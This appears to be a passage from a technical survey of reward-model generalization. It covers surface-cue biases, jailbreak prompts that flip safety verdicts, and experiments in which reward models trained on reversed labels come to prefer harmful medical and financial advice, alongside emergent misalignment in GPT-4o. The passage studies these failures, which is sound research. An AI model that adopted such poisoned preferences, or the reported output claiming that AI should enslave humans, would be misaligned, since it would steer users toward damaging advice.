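Larger LLaMA models generalized better across the large task changes, and their accuracy rose faster with size than the predictability rule's did. Size made no difference on average on the probing shifts. The larger models also shared more of their mistakes with the rule. Results at one size predicted results at the next size well, with a correlation of 0.95 between the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models. The correlation between the 3- and 30-billion-parameter models was 0.74.

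A few examples from the target were sometimes enough to correct a model. On one sycophancy dataset, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with target examples greatly raised accuracy. A preference based on length was harder to correct. In one shift, the shorter response was always right in the source and the longer one was always right in the target. The model still failed on the target even when 10% of its training examples came from there. It may have memorized those examples while continuing to prefer shorter responses elsewhere.

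The researchers also compared seven training methods on the 15 benchmark shifts. A method that matched target training on all of them would average 48% differential elicitation.

| Method | Differential elicitation | Accuracy when trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 86% |
| Linear Artificial Tomography | 9% | 84% |
| Contrastive Representation Arithmetic | 9% | 85% |
| Contrast Consistent Search | 4% | 53% |
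| LoRA | 4% | 94% |
| Examples in the prompt | 1% | 61% |
| Prompt-tuning | −1% | 84% |

Mass Mean Shift was the best method across datasets, although LoRA was the best within a dataset. Mass Mean Shift leaves the network's weights unchanged. It averages the network's internal activations separately over good and bad responses, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction. A response scores higher the more closely its activations align with that direction. Across datasets, reading out what the network already represents worked better than retraining it, which is in line with Le and colleagues' later finding that large changes to the hidden states can hurt generalization.

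But nearly two thirds of Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA, going by the results for individual shifts, came from the shift between short and long responses. LoRA got almost every target pair wrong there, while Mass Mean Shift got about 60% right, slightly better than guessing. On 6 of the 15 shifts, Mass Mean Shift was close to guessing or worse. Because Clymer and colleagues picked shifts on which ordinary training had failed, these averages are weak evidence of how well reward models transfer in general.

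### Familiar text and newer reward models

Later work has studied the influence of pretraining in other ways, without repeating the 69 shifts. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had each model score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and Llama-based models to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before instruction training.

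Christian and colleagues also trained pairs of reward models on identical preferences, changing only the underlying language model. The difference reappeared and faded slowly as the training data grew. This is much better evidence than Clymer and colleagues had that pretraining shapes what a reward model favors. But it comes from one-word answers to questions of taste, and it doesn't show that pretraining determines whether a reward model prefers a working program to a broken one.

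Reward models may also favor words simply for being common. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that all ten models it tested gave higher scores to more frequent words when the prompt asked for the best thing, and seven did so when it asked for the worst. This was partly because frequent words were more positive. With sentiment held constant, the effect was present in two models for "best" and in eight for "worst".

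A reward model can also favor the familiar style of one family of language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how much more likely a response is under one language model than under several others, and compared that with the response's reward. It links reward to the styles of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whose outputs are common in preference data. A reward model that has learned to favor one of these styles could transfer well to any domain where the better answers come from the same family, and badly to other domains.

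In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether training itself increases the preference for predictable text. They followed two 7-billion-parameter language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training as chat assistants. At each stage they gave the model 200 pairs of short stories and measured how often it chose the more predictable one, with length held fixed. When the prompt asked for the better story, the preference for predictable text did not grow by as much as one percentage point in any trained version. With only ten writing prompts, the data can't exclude a rise of about five points on the pairs that differed most. The trained versions did become more sensitive to story length and to the order of presentation.

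Those judges were ordinary language models answering a question, so a scalar reward model might behave differently. Still, the result makes it less likely that training on preferences always pushes a model toward predictable text. The 0.7 correlation and the failures on probing items come from 2023 LLaMA models, each tuned on a few hundred examples. Skywork-Reward-V2 learned from 26 million preference pairs, which may have taught it better standards or only more surface cues.

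### Rewriting responses without changing which one is better

Another way to check whether a reward model relies on a surface cue is to change the cue and see whether the model's verdict changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to RewardBench items. Some affect only the surface, such as adding quotation marks, introducing typing errors or paraphrasing with a language model. Others are specific to one domain, such as renaming the variables in a program. None should change which response is better, although a paraphrase may not keep the exact meaning.

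The study tested ten of the top models on RewardBench in December 2024. The table shows the accuracy of three of them before and after some of the changes. The last of the three generates its verdict as text.

| Change | Domain | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Chat and safety | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
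| Swapped answer formats | Math | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Shortened code | Code | 93% → 91% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 96% |
| Misleading comments | Code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| Most harmful of four jailbreak prompts | Safety | 91% → 87% | 87% → 32% | 92% → 89% |

In mathematics, one surface cue is the format of the final answer. In every RewardBench math pair, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged. The Skywork model's accuracy fell by 22 points, so part of its apparent skill in mathematics had been a preference for boxes. InternLM2's accuracy didn't fall, which shows that a reward model can avoid relying on this cue.

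In code, the models did well when a tool shortened both answers by removing spaces and descriptive names. But nine of the ten fell below 60% when every line of the correct program ended in a comment calling it bad and every line of the wrong program ended in a comment calling it good. This test is hostile, and a careful human reviewer might also wonder about the comments, but they don't affect what either program does.

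For safety, the researchers wrapped dangerous requests in known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to talk a chatbot out of refusing. The effect depended heavily on the model. The accuracy of Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B, one of the generative reward models, fell from 91% to 8% with one jailbreak, while the Skywork model's barely changed. High safety scores on plain requests did not predict this difference.

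Some benchmarks don't reward such cues. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences on its items persisted after paraphrasing, and that style alone could not reliably separate good responses from bad ones. It concludes that the models respond to meaning. This holds for its own items, whose designers kept surface differences small, but it doesn't show that the same models ignore surface cues when they are available.

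### Learning from chat to ignore wording in code

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording, and this experiment bears directly on transfer. They trained on HelpSteer2, a collection of open-ended conversations rated by people, with no explicit coding, arithmetic or safety data. Their loss for a response y with human rating s and paraphrase y′ was

(r(x, y) − s)² + 10 × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

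The first term trains the model to predict the rating, and the second penalizes it for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table shows accuracy on the original and altered items, averaged over all applicable changes.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | With paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
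| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning (code and math) | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty made the model more stable in every category, including code and mathematics, where it had seen no paraphrases in training. It also helped against changes quite unlike paraphrasing. A reward model therefore seems able to learn to ignore irrelevant wording in one domain and apply this in another.

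The transfer had limits. Accuracy on the original items fell in all four categories, and the standard model remained more accurate on safety even when the items were altered. The losses in code and math were still the largest, partly because of the misleading comments, which have no equivalent in chat. The experiment also doesn't show that the model learned to judge code from chat, because Wu and colleagues started from a language model already trained on instructions and don't give its accuracy before preference training.

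### Separating quality from its usual companions

A paraphrase penalty covers only the features that a paraphrase changes. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose Crome, a method meant to work without a list of cues. They divide a response's features into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which are surface cues such as length. They assume that causal features keep their effect when the annotators or writers change, while spurious correlations may not hold.

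Crome adds two kinds of training pair. For the first, a language model names the qualities that matter for a question, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The pair teaches the reward model to respond to that quality. For the second, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the label is a tie, and the loss is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

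where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. If one answer is longer or tidier than the other, the model learns not to score it higher for that reason alone.

The table compares Crome to standard training and to RRM, an earlier method that also adds pairs with mismatched prompts. All three reward models use Gemma 2 9B and the Bradley-Terry loss.

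| RewardBench category | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Chat Hard | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with three language models and two kinds of reward model. In all six cases, Crome beat RRM by 6 to 12 points on safety and by 1 to 10 points on reasoning. On ordinary chat, it did slightly worse than RRM in five of the six. One would expect this pattern if some of the features that help on easy chat pairs hurt performance elsewhere.

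Another explanation is that the rewriting model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied new information. Its improved and worsened answers contain its own judgments about accuracy and safety, which the original preferences may have lacked. Rewriting with a smaller open model still raised average accuracy over RRM, from 82.5% to 85.2%, so the benefit doesn't depend on Gemini in particular. But the smaller model also adds its own judgments. On a reconstruction of *reWordBench*, Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but its accuracy fell nearly as much relative to the original items, by 19.8% compared with 21.5% for RRM.

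The paper also proves, for a simplified case with ideal rewrites, that the error in the reward this method learns grows with the number of causal features but only with the logarithm of the number of spurious ones. The proof assumes that changing a causal feature never changes a spurious one. In practice, a more complete answer is usually longer, and the method includes tie pairs to handle such cases.

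### What a model loses when it stops using a cue

The bias-reduction method in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) made a reward model trained on Skywork's preference data rely less on style, but did not make it better at finding errors. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.3%. It fell from 87.6% to 74.0% on easy comparisons, and from 70.0% to 68.7% when both answers had the same style. A cruder correction based only on length gave the model the opposite bias, with accuracy of 72.0% on hard comparisons and 46.3% on easy ones.

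Surface cues can also be informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which suppressing the length cue lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. It argues that reward models typically use several correlated cues, so suppressing one makes the others more influential.

Surface cues are more useful for some kinds of task than for others. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that separate good responses from bad ones. In the Focus category, nine of the ten strongest features were properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In the category for precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features passed its tests. A reward model that relies on formatting could therefore do well or badly in Focus, depending on which formatting it prefers, and gain nothing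 in the precise instructions category.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared such preferences with people's. The models it tested favored the more structured response 89.5% of the time, and across all the biases studied, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Further training on pairs built to counter these biases lowered the average disagreement by only 6.9%.

### When the prompt decides which style is right

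None of these tests varies what the user wants, so they can't show whether a reward model adapts to it. In case studies by Luo and colleagues, some models applied one standard to scientific, creative and educational tasks, and some chose a short answer where the question called for a full explanation.

*RMGAP* tests this directly, with 1,097 items in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each item, language models wrote four responses to the same basic question, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a prompt for each response that makes that response the right choice. In one item, the basic question is what armed robbery is. A terse, formal definition is right for someone preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation is right for someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases,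 so there are twelve prompts per item.

The main score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model rates the response that fits the prompt above the one that doesn't. A stricter score counts an item as correct only if the model rates the right response above all three others. Because every response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, a model that ignores the stated preference gets exactly 50% on the first score and 25% on the second, whatever other features it rewards, such as length or good formatting.

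| Pairwise accuracy | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 66.9% | 63.5% | 61.9% | 66.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 72.2% | 65.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 69.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 56.4% | 56.0% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 55.4% |
| Predictability under Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 61.3% |

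The best scalar model's score was about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect. On the stricter measure, it picked the right response 49.2% of the time, ranging from 56.1% in chat to 42.0% in reasoning. So a current reward model responds to what the prompt asks for in all four domains, but far from reliably.

The reasoning items contain only correct solutions, and the safety items contain only harmless requests and no refusals, so a model could do well on both without being able to find an error or recognize a dangerous request. *RMGAP* attributes the low reasoning scores to the nature of the task, since derivations and programs leave less room for differences in style. But Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranked all four responses at once, scored slightly above its own average on reasoning. That model could detect the differences, so the items alone can't be the reason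 the small scalar models did poorly on reasoning.

The rule in the last row of the table also scores responses by predictability. Similar to Clymer and colleagues' rule, it adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, giving each token 7% less weight than the one before. About 90% of the weight falls on the first 32 tokens, so the score depends mostly on whether the opening suits the prompt. The rule scored 61.3%, and in safety it came within five points of the best scalar model. *RMGAP* doesn't report how often the scalar models and this rule choose the same response, so it is unclear whether today's reward models still share its mistakes, as LLaMA's did.

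Small changes in wording also affected the verdicts. The best scalar model put the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt only 58% of the time, and Qwen3-235B only 16%. Language models wrote the prompts and the responses, and people checked a fifth of the items. Without a human score on the same comparisons, it's hard to know how much of the missing 30 points is due to poor judgment and how much to prompts that don't clearly favor one response.

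## Can training on one domain reverse a reward model's judgments in others?

Training a reward model on deliberately reversed labels in one domain is a useful test of transfer. If the model judges several domains by one shared feature, training that reverses the feature's effect in one domain should also reverse the model's judgments in the others. If it has learned a separate rule for each domain, only its judgments in the training domain should change. The test can reveal transfer even in a strong model that already judges every pair correctly, because its accuracy can still fall.

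An experiment on a language model gave researchers reason to expect such damage to spread. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. About 20% of the trained model's answers to a set of questions unrelated to code were hostile or harmful, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans, while none of the original model's answers were. They call this emergent misalignment.

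### One thousand pairs of bad advice

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, looked for the same effect in reward models. They took two 8-billion-parameter scalar reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. They trained each on 1,000 preference pairs of either all medical or all financial advice, with the harmful answer labeled as the better one.

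In one financial pair, a 27-year-old has $11,000 of credit card debt at 22% interest and a new employer that matches retirement contributions. The sound answer is to contribute enough to get the full match, then pay off the card. The harmful answer is to put off the retirement plan until the debt is gone. Its supporting calculation is wrong by a factor of about ten, though nothing in the answer's tone suggests a mistake.

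Puri and Prakash took several steps to keep surface cues from distinguishing sound answers from harmful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 799 test pairs, so a reward model couldn't succeed by recognizing one generator's style. The models wrote sound and harmful answers in separate passes, with length and hedging set independently of the label. About half of the harmful answers recommended something damaging and the rest discouraged something necessary, so a simple preference for acting or for waiting wouldn't fit the labels. The users in the prompts stated no plans or beliefs, so an answer couldn't flatter them by agreeing.

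The table shows how often the Llama model scored the harmful answer higher. The third column is for a control model trained to prefer politeness.

| Test domain | Before training | Politeness control | Medical training | Financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0% | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Financial | 0% | 3% | 83% | **100%** |
| Home and DIY safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
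| Medical | 0% | 22% | **99%** | 97% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Sports | 0% | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 0% | 6% | 86% | 98% |

The medical model scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs and the financial model in 97%, averaged over the seven domains each had not trained on. The Qwen model's averages were similar, at about 90% and 95%. For the first two models, pairwise accuracy fell from 100% to 14% and 3%, whereas a model that could no longer distinguish good advice from bad would have scored about 50%.

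The reversal spread unevenly across domains. After medical training, harmful answers outscored sound ones by an average of 5.4 points in medicine, 4.1 in home safety, 1.1 in finance and only 0.2 in relationships. Financial training reversed judgments more widely, but its effect was also largest in finance.

A reward model can also fall below chance without reversed labels. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on ordinary preferences about helpfulness alone. On one set of dangerous requests in RewardBench, those models preferred the refusal only 0.2% of the time. But helping is usually right in the training domain and wrong for dangerous requests, a conflict that doesn't exist between sound medical advice and sound legal advice.

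### What the politeness control rules out

Medical training alone doesn't reverse a reward model's judgment of advice. To check whether any narrow training damages a reward model, whatever the data, Puri and Prakash trained the control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favored the politer one. Before training, the Llama model preferred the politer answer in 40% of these pairs, so it had something to learn. After the same number of training steps with the same settings, it preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of all test pairs.

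Some of that 9.5% may come from wording. In the control's training data, the politer answers were 29% longer on average and contained 37% more hedging words. They also tended to be vaguer, leaving out possible causes that the other answer named. The harmful answers in the test set hedge more than the sound ones, so a model that had learned to reward hedging would sometimes score them higher. The harmful training sets had almost no difference in hedging, so hedging can't explain the 86% and 97%.

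A reward model could also have learned to prefer a reassuring tone, which is harder to rule out. The instructions for writing harmful medical answers asked for a calm, self-assured tone with no disclaimers, and Puri and Prakash note that their harmful answers tend to be more reassuring. They built the training and test sets the same way. If that method made harmful answers more reassuring whichever language model wrote them, switching language models wouldn't reveal the preference.

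The control also reversed a much weaker preference. On the medical test pairs, the original Llama model scored sound advice about 36 points above harmful advice. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, reversing the label on such a pair gives a loss of about 36, while a pair on which the model is indifferent gives about 0.7. A closer control would reverse another strong preference in medicine, such as the one for answers that address the question. It would show whether the spread to other kinds of advice depends on harmful content or results from reversing any strong preference in medicine.

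### How a turn of a few degrees reverses the order

One can picture the last token's hidden state, h, and the weights of the scoring layer, w, as two arrows in a space with thousands of dimensions. The score is then

r = w · h = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos α

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the arrows and α is the angle between them. The score is positive when the angle is below 90°, zero at 90° and negative above it.

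Puri and Prakash measured these quantities for the average sound and harmful answers in the test set. In the original Llama model, the scoring weights have a length of 0.992. The average hidden state for sound answers has a length of 145.2 and forms an angle of 77.9° with the weights. For harmful answers, the length is 144.4 and the angle is 92.8°.

sound: 0.992 × 145.2 × cos 77.9° ≈ 30.1

harmful: 0.992 × 144.4 × cos 92.8° ≈ −7.0

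The difference is about 37 points, which matches the average gap between the model's actual scores. Almost all of the 37 points come from the 14.9° difference between the two angles, since the lengths are nearly equal.

The next table gives the angles and scores after each kind of training, calculated from the published lengths and cosines.

| Llama reward model | Sound: angle | Sound: score | Harmful: angle | Harmful: score |
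|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9° | 30.1 | 92.8° | −7.0 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 0.1 | 91.1° | −2.9 |
| Medical training | 90.0° | 0.0 | 89.0° | 2.6 |
| Financial training | 90.3° | −0.8 | 88.9° | 2.8 |

All three kinds of training moved both angles close to 90°, where one degree changes the score by about 2.5 points. In the control, the angle for sound answers was still 1.2° smaller. After harmful training, the order reversed, with a gap of 1.0° in the medical model and 1.4° in the financial one. The Qwen model showed the same pattern. Its gap was 9.0° before training, 1.4° in the control, and 1.2° to 1.3° in the opposite direction after harmful training.

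The score for sound advice fell by about 30 points in both the medical model and the control, so harmful labels did not cause most of that fall. The two models differed in their scores for harmful answers, which ended 5.5 points higher after medical training than after politeness training.

The reversed gap is small compared with the original one because widening it further would barely reduce the loss. By the end of training, the medical model scored harmful medical answers 5.4 points above sound ones on average, and a pair with that gap has a loss of only about 0.005.

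Training also moved the hidden states of sound and harmful answers closer together. For Llama, the angle between them fell from 27.6° to about 4° in the control and both harmful models. For Qwen, it fell from 31.3° to 8.0° in the control and to just under 12° in the harmful models. Puri and Prakash call this narrowing "compression" and found it in all eight of their trained reward models, including two in which they updated every weight instead of a small added set.

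The compression occurred mostly at the last token. With the hidden states averaged over the whole response, the angle in the Llama model fell only from 28.8° to about 22°. The network still represented sound and harmful advice differently while processing it, but much less of that difference reached the token that determines the score.

After 10 of 63 training steps, the gap between the two angles to the scoring weights had shrunk by 70% in the Llama model and 60% in the Qwen model, but the models still preferred the harmful answer in less than 10% of pairs. Puri and Prakash conclude that the gap shrinks first and the content of the training data then decides the order. Some of that sequence is unavoidable, because a gap can't change from 37 points in one direction to 3 in the other without first becoming small. The control is better evidence that these are separate effects, because its gap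 shrank without reversing.

The training recipe may have caused part of the compression because it included reward centering, a penalty that pulls scores toward zero. The penalty is usually 0.01 times the square of the sum of the two scores, so two sound answers that each score 30 would add 36 to the loss, far more than the preference between them would. The control could have lowered its loss fastest by moving every score toward zero, and its sound answers did end up scoring 0.1. Training without the penalty would show how much of the compression comes from preference learning.

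The scoring weights turned by less than half a degree, so the reversal took place in the network that produces the hidden state. Beyond that, the angles add little to the scores, because the lengths of the vectors hardly changed. They also don't explain why medical training should affect legal advice.

### The same pairs in language models

Puri and Prakash also trained the language models underlying the two reward models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on the same data. They trained one version of each to write the harmful answers and another on the full pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. Like Clymer and colleagues, they treated the answer with the higher average log-probability per token as the one a language model preferred. The table shows how often each model preferred the harmful answer across all eight domains.

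| Language model and training data | Before training | Trained to write harmful answers | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The reward models did change more on these measures, but the measures aren't equivalent. A reward model's score rates the answer directly, whereas the probability a language model gives an answer also depends on how ordinary the wording is. Even before training, the language models counted as preferring about a quarter of the harmful answers.

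This matters most for the DPO models. RewardBench scores them by how much training raised an answer's probability, but Puri and Prakash used the final probability. A harmful answer that became much more likely during training would therefore still count as rejected if the sound answer had been likely enough beforehand. Subtracting the starting values would make the comparison fairer and would probably narrow the gap.

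The DPO version of the Llama model shifted heavily toward harmful advice while the angle between sound and harmful answers grew from 19.0° to more than 50°. A model can therefore reverse many of its preferences without compression, at least when its training signal comes from every token instead of only the last.

A language model's preferences can differ from what it writes. On the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used, the models trained to write harmful answers gave misaligned responses between 1.2% and 8% of the time. The DPO models gave none in 800 responses. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation when they deleted a tiny share of a language model's weights. The model became much worse at producing harmful responses but could still recognize harmful requests. What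 language models write is therefore an imperfect guide to how reward models judge.

Model size may also matter differently for reward models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open language models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The reward models reversed their judgments at 8 billion parameters. But the reward models' test questions closely resembled their training questions, while Schreiber and Goldstein asked models trained on code to complete sentences about topics such as power and betrayal.

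### What RewardBench 2 missed

The reversed reward models still scored well on RewardBench 2. The table gives each original model's score and its change, in points, after medical and financial training.

| RewardBench 2 category | Llama, original | Medical | Financial | Qwen, original | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.4 | −7.7 | −6.6 | 80.1 | −5.1 | −4.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 65.3 | −11.9 | −9.7 | 49.4 | −5.0 | −5.3 |
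| Math | 78.1 | −2.7 | −6.0 | 75.7 | −0.3 | +1.1 |
| Safety | 96.3 | −11.0 | −6.6 | 94.0 | −12.2 | −11.8 |
| Focus | 98.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 | 96.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Ties | 80.5 | +2.6 | +0.8 | 72.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Overall | 83.8 | −5.3 | −4.8 | 77.9 | −3.5 | −3.1 |

Both reversed Llama models scored higher overall than the original Qwen model. A developer choosing by overall score would have picked a reward model that almost always prefers harmful advice and rejected one that never preferred it in 799 pairs.

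A reward model can score 85% or 90% on safety even after its preference between good and harmful advice has reversed, because the safety category mostly tests whether to refuse a dangerous request. In the advice pairs, the request is innocent and both answers try to help, but one of them would hurt the person who followed it.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In the Llama models, harmful training and the politeness control both reduced the spread of scores on RewardBench 2 to between a sixth and a third of its original size. The ranking of responses mostly stayed the same, so the category scores showed little of this change.

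Puri and Prakash don't report the control's accuracy on RewardBench 2, so it's unclear whether the harmful labels caused the losses. Narrow training of any kind might have lowered accuracy by several points, especially in precise instruction following, which was already the weakest category.

### One standard for advice, or for everything?

These experiments are good evidence that the reward models use something in common to judge different kinds of advice. Training the Llama model on 1,000 medical pairs also reversed its judgments about law and home safety, which would not have happened if it had separate rules for each subject. But the training did not reverse the models' judgments on everything. A fully reversed model would score below 25%, the accuracy of guessing on most of RewardBench 2, and these models stayed far above that, even on factuality. Whatever the training reversed was broad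 enough to cover eight kinds of advice but was not a general preference for true or relevant answers.

The effect weakened as the questions moved away from advice. Puri and Prakash had Claude write 100 pairs of answers to each of the eight open-ended questions. The Llama model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training, while the Qwen model did so in 24% and 51%. The control rate was below 1% for both models. Most of the Llama model's harmful choices came from a few questions. Its rates were 69% and 90% on a question about a troubled marriage, which is close to a request for advice, but 0% and 3% on one about historical figures.

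Language models show a similar decline with distance. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared each test prompt's hidden state in the original model with the average hidden state of the training prompts. The trained model's answers tended to be less harmful the farther the prompt was from that average. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, using whichever layer gave the strongest correlation.

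Their results also bear on whether a reversal in advice would spread to code. In one language model, the internal direction associated with misalignment after training on medical advice closely resembled the one after training on financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

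Orgad and colleagues found more sharing between domains, but they compared only medical, financial and sports advice. Deleting weights identified in one of these domains often reduced the misalignment caused by later training in another. Together, the two studies are consistent with a mechanism that different kinds of advice share but code may not. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes rival explanations based on a misaligned persona, the intent implied by the training data, and the training process itself. It also reports that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can behave badly in different ways, so equal rates in two domains may have different causes.

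The reward model results come from two models by one developer, and Puri and Prakash ran almost every configuration only once. They repeated one with 1,500 pairs and saw the same reversal. Updating all of the Llama model's weights on the medical data also gave a harmful preference of 93%. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be an accident of a single run, but the differences between the medical and financial models could be.

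There is little evidence for domains beyond advice. Puri and Prakash built no preference pairs for code or mathematics, so the math prompts in RewardBench 2 are the only check on either. The Llama model got about 5 more of these prompts wrong after medical training and 11 more after financial training, while the Qwen model's score hardly changed. Reversing these models' judgment of advice did not reverse their judgment of mathematics. No one has tried the opposite experiment, training a reward model to prefer faulty proofs or insecure programs and then testing it on advice.

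## Do the domains help or hurt each other when trained together?

When a reward model trains on several domains at once, examples from one domain might improve its judgment in the others, or it might get better at one domain and worse at another.

### Adding mathematics, then code, then safety

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained generative reward models on about 74,000 preference pairs, split almost evenly among mathematics, code and safety. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with no special training as a judge, and used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's written critiques more likely if they end in the right verdict. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

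| Training data | Safety | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Math | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Math and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Math, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Only the second row measures transfer from a single domain. Training on mathematics raised accuracy on code by 4.8 points, or 47 of 984 pairs, and lowered accuracy on safety by 3.0 points, or 22 of 740 pairs.

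The result also holds on average across four benchmarks per domain. Training on math raised code accuracy from 62.9% to 68.6% and lowered safety accuracy from 59.9% to 56.3%. A model trained only on code reached 74.1% on the code tests, so math training gave about half the improvement of code training. Few other transfer experiments report both the starting accuracy and the accuracy after training on the target domain.

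Some of the gain on code may come from learning how to compare two responses and state a verdict. That skill should also have helped with safety, but accuracy there fell. One possible reason for the drop is that the better response in mathematics always solves the problem, while in safety the better response is sometimes a refusal.

The other rows are harder to interpret. Adding code seems to have lowered math accuracy on RewardBench by 2.5 points, but RewardBench's math pairs contain the giveaway described earlier, a box around the correct answer. Across the four math benchmarks, accuracy rose slightly when code was added, from 83.9% to 84.7%. Adding safety lowered math accuracy by 1.3 points on RewardBench and by an average of 3.0 points across the four benchmarks. Code accuracy rose at every step, even when the new data was about safety.

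### How one domain's updates can undo another's

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. For each domain, the gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how fast that domain's loss rises as the weight increases. A training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. When several domains share a model, the step follows a weighted sum of their gradients. The resulting change in the loss for domain e is approximately

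ΔL_e ≈ −η [λ_e ‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d (g_e · g_d)]

Here η is the step size, g_e is the gradient for domain e, λ_e is that domain's weight in training, and the sum runs over the other domains d. The first term is the progress that domain e makes from its own examples. Domain d's examples also help domain e if the product g_e · g_d is positive, meaning the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and interfere with it if the product is negative.

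Suppose a model has only two weights, and that the gradient is (4, 2) for math and (−2, 1) for safety. The squared lengths are 20 and 5, and the product of the two gradients is 4 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = −6. With equal domain weights of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the losses change as follows:

math: −0.01 × [0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−6)] = −0.07

safety: −0.01 × [0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−6)] = +0.005

Math improves and safety gets slightly worse, because the math gradient is twice as long and dominates the step. If safety gets two thirds of the weight, both improve, with loss changes of about −0.027 for math and −0.013 for safety. No choice of weights could improve both if the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions.

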